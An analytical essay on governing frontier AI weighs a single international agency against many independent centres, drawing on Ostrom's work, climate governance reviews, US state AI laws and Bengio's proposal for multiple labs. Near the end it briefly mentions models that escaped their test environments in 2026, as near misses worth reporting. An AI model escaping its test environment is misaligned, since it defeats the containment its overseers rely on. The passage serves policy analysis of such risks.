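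Layered monitoring could also make inspections less intrusive. An auditor could remotely send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring. This partly answers the objection that AI is intangible software and therefore hard to inspect, because training a frontier model still takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity.

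The plan's main weakness is its membership. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of rivalry, fear of espionage and Chinese anger at export controls on chips. Such an agency could supervise many countries that import chips but would not be a global authority. It would also need the support of the United States, which now opposes international regulation. Countries without advanced chips may see the arrangement as unfair, as many see the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states under the NPT.

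An international layer can also fail if it relies too heavily on what countries declare. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, though each country decides whether to accept it. To avoid this problem with AI, Belfield proposes a registry that would track every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, beginning with reports from six companies. All six are American or Taiwanese, so the registry would at first miss any chips China makes for itself.

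## The case for many centres

Belfield's plan puts an international agency above national regulators. Supporters of polycentric governance think many problems don't need a single authority at the top if independent decision-makers take account of one another and follow some shared rules. The idea comes from research on American cities. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, applied it to climate change, and several writers now make similar arguments about AI.

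### Los Angeles and its neighbours

In the 1950s many reformers believed that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. One area might contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts, and reformers usually proposed merging them into a single large unit, nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) that Gargantua suits some services, such as harbours and airports, but is clumsy at others. For example, residents might wait two or three years for a pavement they were willing to pay for themselves.

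An area is called polycentric if it has many formally independent centres of decision. Whether those centres also form a system has to be checked case by case. They form one if their behaviour is coherent and predictable because they compete, make contracts, cooperate or use some means of settling conflicts.

Starting in 1954, for example, Lakewood and other small cities near Los Angeles bought most of their services from the county or other suppliers. A city could order police protection in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, so it could decide how much policing it wanted without running a police force. Similarly, a country with no AI testers could decide what it needs to know about a model and pay another country's institute to find out, though it would inherit that institute's mistakes.

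Smog was harder to control. Pasadena suffered badly from it, but the city covered too little of the area where the smog formed. Responsibility passed to counties, and then increasingly to the state. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that a government's boundaries must contain the events it is supposed to control. Otherwise each city excuses its own inaction by pointing to its neighbours, since a strict rule would burden only its own firms. They thought governments may need sanctions to enforce a joint decision when costs and benefits fall unevenly.

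In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) later listed three conditions for such a system to perform well. Its units must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must cooperate where joint work benefits them, and there must be a way to resolve their conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general rules within which the units adjust to one another. Somebody must be able to enforce such rules with sanctions. State courts did this in southern California, for example when cities that pumped water from the same underground basins disputed each other's claims.

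### Polycentric or merely fragmented

A simple way to tell a polycentric system from a fragmented one is to pick two AI institutions and suppose that one of them finds a danger, changes a rule or stops work. In a polycentric system, the other hears about it and is free to respond, and both know how to settle any disagreement. If the first institution's action has no effect on the other, the system is fragmented, however many institutions it has.

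| Condition | Where frontier AI governance meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Centres can act on their own | The EU can demand information from developers and fine them | The British institute depends on American developers and, in practice, on the White House |
| They adjust to one another | Institutes compared test scores and corrected an error | China's institute is outside the network |
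| They share some rules | Institutes agree on how to report a test | Countries have no common minimum for training or release |
| Somebody can settle conflicts | Courts can do so within the EU and the United States | No court or arbitrator decides disputes between countries over access to models |

The institutes' technical work passes the test fairly well, but most of the rest of today's arrangements fail it. For instance, when Britain lost early access to American models in September 2026, it had to lobby to get it back. Polycentric governance of frontier AI is therefore still largely a proposal, and the faults of the current arrangements are weak evidence against it.

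Separate institutions sometimes organise themselves. Cihon and colleagues point out that the postwar tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually merged into the World Trade Organization. But this took decades, and governments spent many of those years forum shopping or doing nothing.

### Learning from different rules

If countries try different rules, they can compare the results and copy what works. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Elinor Ostrom argued that policies at any scale can be wrong and that nobody learns without trial and error. For example, she described how the Canadian government relied in the late 1980s on a model of how quickly northern cod reproduce. Fishers in Newfoundland predicted a collapse, but the government assured them its model was correct. The stock collapsed in 1992, and the government had to ban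 fishing for northern cod.

We can learn from institutions trying different approaches only if somebody measures the results, and the measuring is often done badly. Elinor Ostrom cites a study of 93 randomly chosen projects under the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for trading emission cuts. In most cases the consultants who checked the claimed cuts lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each project.

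Officials may also prefer to avoid comparisons. Ostrom and colleagues observed that local administrators who wanted to avoid conflict tended to agree on common professional standards, negotiate in secret and withhold information about their differences. AI institutes face a similar temptation. The network probably found its second joint test easier to publish because it left the two models' results unlabelled.

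### Three American state laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois are a small test of whether governments learn by copying. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but California normally allows 15 days for a report, while New York allows 72 hours. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which no state had done before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

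The states clearly copied one another, but they have had little chance to learn from the results. In December 2025, New York's governor agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act along the lines of California's SB 53, before SB 53 had taken effect and before any developer had filed a report under it. Illinois acted only six months after SB 53 took effect. The states copied a text that had proved politically viable in California, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents.

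Having several states gave audits a second chance. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has now adopted audits, and the other states will be able to see what the auditors find.

The laws' effects will be hard to compare because the laws cover the same few companies. A developer that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours has little reason to wait another 12 days to tell California, so researchers will struggle to see what difference the longer deadline makes. In effect, the strictest state sets the standard for all of them, as in a best-shot task. A second state with the same deadline helps mainly if the first repeals its law, so the combined effect is less than additive.

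Conditions for learning are also unusually good among US states. They share a language, a legal tradition and federal courts that can settle their disputes. The federal government they share can also end their experiments in AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws.

### Speed

Independent centres can start without waiting for everyone else. After decades of failed negotiations, Elinor Ostrom thought it unreasonable to wait for an effective global climate policy. In AI, a few governments have moved quickly. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the G7 had begun work on a code of conduct, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from developers, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

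These steps were quick partly because they bound nobody. For some tasks, it also matters much less when the first country acts than when the last one does. Suppose that five countries each take between one and ten years to adopt a rule, with every duration equally likely. On average, the first adopts it after 2.5 years and the last after 8.5. The world benefits from the first date if the task is to discover a hazard and publish it, but has to wait for the last if the task is to halt a kind of training that any of the five could carry out.

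### Fit to local conditions

People close to a problem, like the cod fishers, often know things that a distant authority does not. This applies to much of the defence against misuse. A hospital's weak points depend on its own software and staff, and a reviewer who speaks Telugu can notice a harmful answer that an automatic grader accepts.

This argument applies much less to the model itself. A model that can help design a pathogen can do so in Nairobi as well as in Oslo, and the effects of losing control of AI would not stay local. The polycentric theorists' own rule about boundaries supports this objection. A dangerous training run is like smog over Pasadena, since most of the people at risk live outside the jurisdiction that could stop it. The theory therefore favours local centres for protecting hospitals and a much larger unit for limiting training.

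### Legitimacy

Supporters also expect people to accept rules more readily if they helped make them. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists at least six advantages of polycentric systems, including perceived legitimacy as well as competition and cooperation between decision-makers.

The history of water in Los Angeles shows what can happen without consent. The city built the region's first great aqueduct alone, then used the water to force neighbouring areas to merge with it. This caused so much opposition that later projects had to rely on cooperation, and a coalition of cities brought in water from the Colorado River. A host state that uses access to its AI models as leverage might similarly push other countries to build their own, which would add developers to the race.

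However, regular checking may matter more than local consent. Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues studied 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Groups that regularly monitored their forest and punished rule-breakers had forests in better condition, regardless of their formal organisation or the strength of their social ties. The study shows an association, and people may also be more willing to guard a forest that is already in good condition. But the finding suggests that AI institutes should not rely on goodwill alone.

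A deeper problem is that national institutions answer only to their own citizens. Ostrom and colleagues describe a city that discharges its sewage downstream, where the people affected have no say. Most of the world is in the same position with respect to American and Chinese AI developers. A national institute in Kenya may be entirely legitimate there and still give Kenyans no vote on what a company trains in California. An international body could give them one, although a weak vote in a large assembly might bring little influence.

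### When one centre fails

If a single authority is captured or loses its most powerful member, everything that depends on it suffers, whereas a system with many centres may carry on. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, hundreds of American mayors and companies pledged to keep working towards the agreement's goals.

American AI policy has a similar backup. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state's SB 53 still applies to them if the federal government loses interest in safety. This is an advantage of having more than one centre inside the host country. Centres in other countries are weaker backups, because none of them could order a company to stop a training run in Texas.

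The benefit of having many institutions therefore depends on how many could do the job of one that failed. Even those may share its weakness, because a company that has captured one institute by controlling its access to models can put the same pressure on the others.

### What studies of climate governance found

Climate policy has become more polycentric since the 2015 Paris Agreement, so researchers have had some time to study the results. In *Polycentric Climate Governance*, Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024) reviewed the evidence on cutting emissions. They searched a large database for articles published since 2015 that used the term, found 86, and analysed the 28 that were not purely theoretical and fit their questions.

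Eleven of the 28 studies compared several cases or sites, and ten examined only one. Most of the studies of a particular country or place were about Europe, and none covered the global scale. The review can therefore explain how local and national efforts influence each other, but it cannot show how much many centres together have reduced emissions, or whether one central body would have done better.

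Its clearest finding is that national governments remain very important because they set targets, provide money and punish non-compliance. Without them, private schemes can turn into greenwashing, where companies merely appear to protect the environment. Local projects spread mainly by sharing knowledge, often through international networks of cities. But these cities also compete for investment and "green" jobs, which makes them less willing to share.

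Researchers have paid less attention to power. One of the studies found that international climate initiatives have many separate institutions, but that most are headquartered in North America and Europe. Another described how officials and politicians responsible for Australia's Great Barrier Reef avoided carrying out existing laws. AI governance could easily look polycentric in the same misleading way, with many institutes formally sharing authority while a few governments make the decisions.

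Kellner and colleagues searched only for studies that used the term "polycentric", so they may have missed research that described the same efforts in other words. Central schemes have also had failures. Under Kyoto's trading scheme, refrigerant makers could earn credits for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23, and the credits became so valuable that some firms made more of the gas just to destroy it. Elinor Ostrom cites an estimate that buyers paid €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

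She also acknowledged the weaknesses of smaller efforts. Emissions may move to places without rules, some countries contribute nothing, and inconsistent policies can discourage companies from developing cleaner technology. She accepted that global policies were needed and objected only to relying on them alone.

### From gradual harm to sudden harm

Having many centres suits emissions policy because each tonne avoided reduces the damage, so a country that acts alone still achieves something. The damage also builds up over decades, which leaves time to correct a bad policy. Neither applies to an irreversible loss of control over AI, because one careless developer could cause it and there would be no chance to correct the policy afterwards.

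A simple calculation suggests that governments should be free to experiment with different rules for dangerous AI. Suppose ten countries could each cause a catastrophe, any proposed rule has a 30% chance of working perfectly, and a country with a bad rule has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during a trial period. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere during the trial is 30% if each country tries its own rule, and 28% if all ten adopt the same untested rule. But the chance that at least one country has found a rule that works is 97% with ten rules and only 30% with one. Variety adds little risk in this example because most of the danger comes from not knowing which rules work.

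It is hard to tell good rules from bad ones after a trial. A bad rule still gets through the trial without a catastrophe 95% of the time, so a country that sees a neighbour's clean record can raise its confidence that the neighbour's rule is good only from 30% to 31%. Governments can judge climate policy by measuring emissions every year, but they have no similar measure for a catastrophe that has not happened.

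Near misses can fill part of this gap. If 60% of bad rules produced a near miss that other countries heard about, a clean record would raise confidence in a rule to 53%. The case for learning from variety therefore depends on countries reporting incidents, especially failures that did no harm, such as the models that escaped their test environments in 2026. If countries keep their near misses secret, they still take the risks of trying different rules but lose the lessons.

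### A network modelled on the internet

The fullest argument for many centres in AI policy is *Network architecture for global AI policy* by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (Brookings Institution, 2025). They consider it premature to consolidate AI governance and want to extend what they call a network of networks. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute data when one path fails. If several bodies work on the same problem, some will fail and others will do better than expected, which gives policymakers natural experiments.

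They also argue that institutes are worth more together than separately, citing Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the square of its number of members. Five institutes can form 10 pairs and ten can form 45, so doubling the membership more than quadruples the possible exchanges. But an exchange is valuable only if each side knows something the other does not. If ten institutes all get their information from the same three companies, most of the 45 pairs will have little to exchange.

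The comparison with the internet has a more serious flaw. Additional routes make the internet more reliable because a message needs only one open route. Redundancy helps with such best-shot tasks, but not with a weakest-link task like preventing dangerous models, which fails if even one country permits them. Kerry and colleagues partly recognise this. They warn that divergent rules can let companies exploit the differences and start a race to the bottom, and note that the internet's design spread harmful content and left security flaws for engineers to repair later. Brookings discloses that Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, but says donors do not influence its findings.

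*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The analysis found that very different bodies had converged on similar aims, including accountability, data protection and security cooperation, although the researchers had expected fragmentation. Their methods varied. To make AI decisions open to challenge, for example, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC emphasises giving human officials the final say, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants governments to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them.

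Turbov concludes that countries should judge a partner's rules by whether they achieve the same result, and stop demanding identical ones. This would make cooperation much easier and keep the variety that protects against shared mistakes.

The documents are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They show only what the bodies say they want, and two methods with the same stated aim may work very differently in practice. The bodies also share many members, so their agreement is not entirely independent. The United States, for example, belongs to the UN, the OECD, NATO, APEC and the G20. The shared aims mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, and agreement on climate and health applications is weak evidence that governments would accept equivalent limits on frontier training.

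### Many overseers, few developers

An argument for many overseers can easily turn into an argument for many developers, since both spread power more widely. Unlike a new testing institute, however, a new developer adds a competitor to the race.

In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a middle option, a multilateral network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories that would study safe AI and defences against dangerous AI. He prefers several laboratories to one so that no single failure or seizure of power is decisive. If one government turned authoritarian or one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have comparable AI to resist with. Forethought's plan for a single project, by contrast, relies on the project's lead over everyone else.

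Which design is safer depends on whether accidents or seizures of power are more likely. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident and an 8% chance that somebody captures it, and a captured laboratory is disastrous only if no free one remains to stop it. If these events are independent, the total risk is as follows.

| Number of laboratories | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
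| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% |

A second laboratory removes most of the danger of capture, and each additional laboratory after that mainly adds another chance of an accident. The result also depends on the laboratories not racing. If competition raised each one's accident risk from 2% to 5%, the total risk with two laboratories would be 10.3%, slightly higher than with one. Bengio's proposal therefore relies heavily on its multilateral oversight, which would have to keep the laboratories cooperating on safety but independent enough to resist one another.

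By the same calculation, there is no reason to limit the number of overseers, as long as they don't hold copies of the models. A government that wants to add a centre takes much less risk by founding an oversight institute than by financing a national frontier developer, even if it justifies both on the grounds of diversity.
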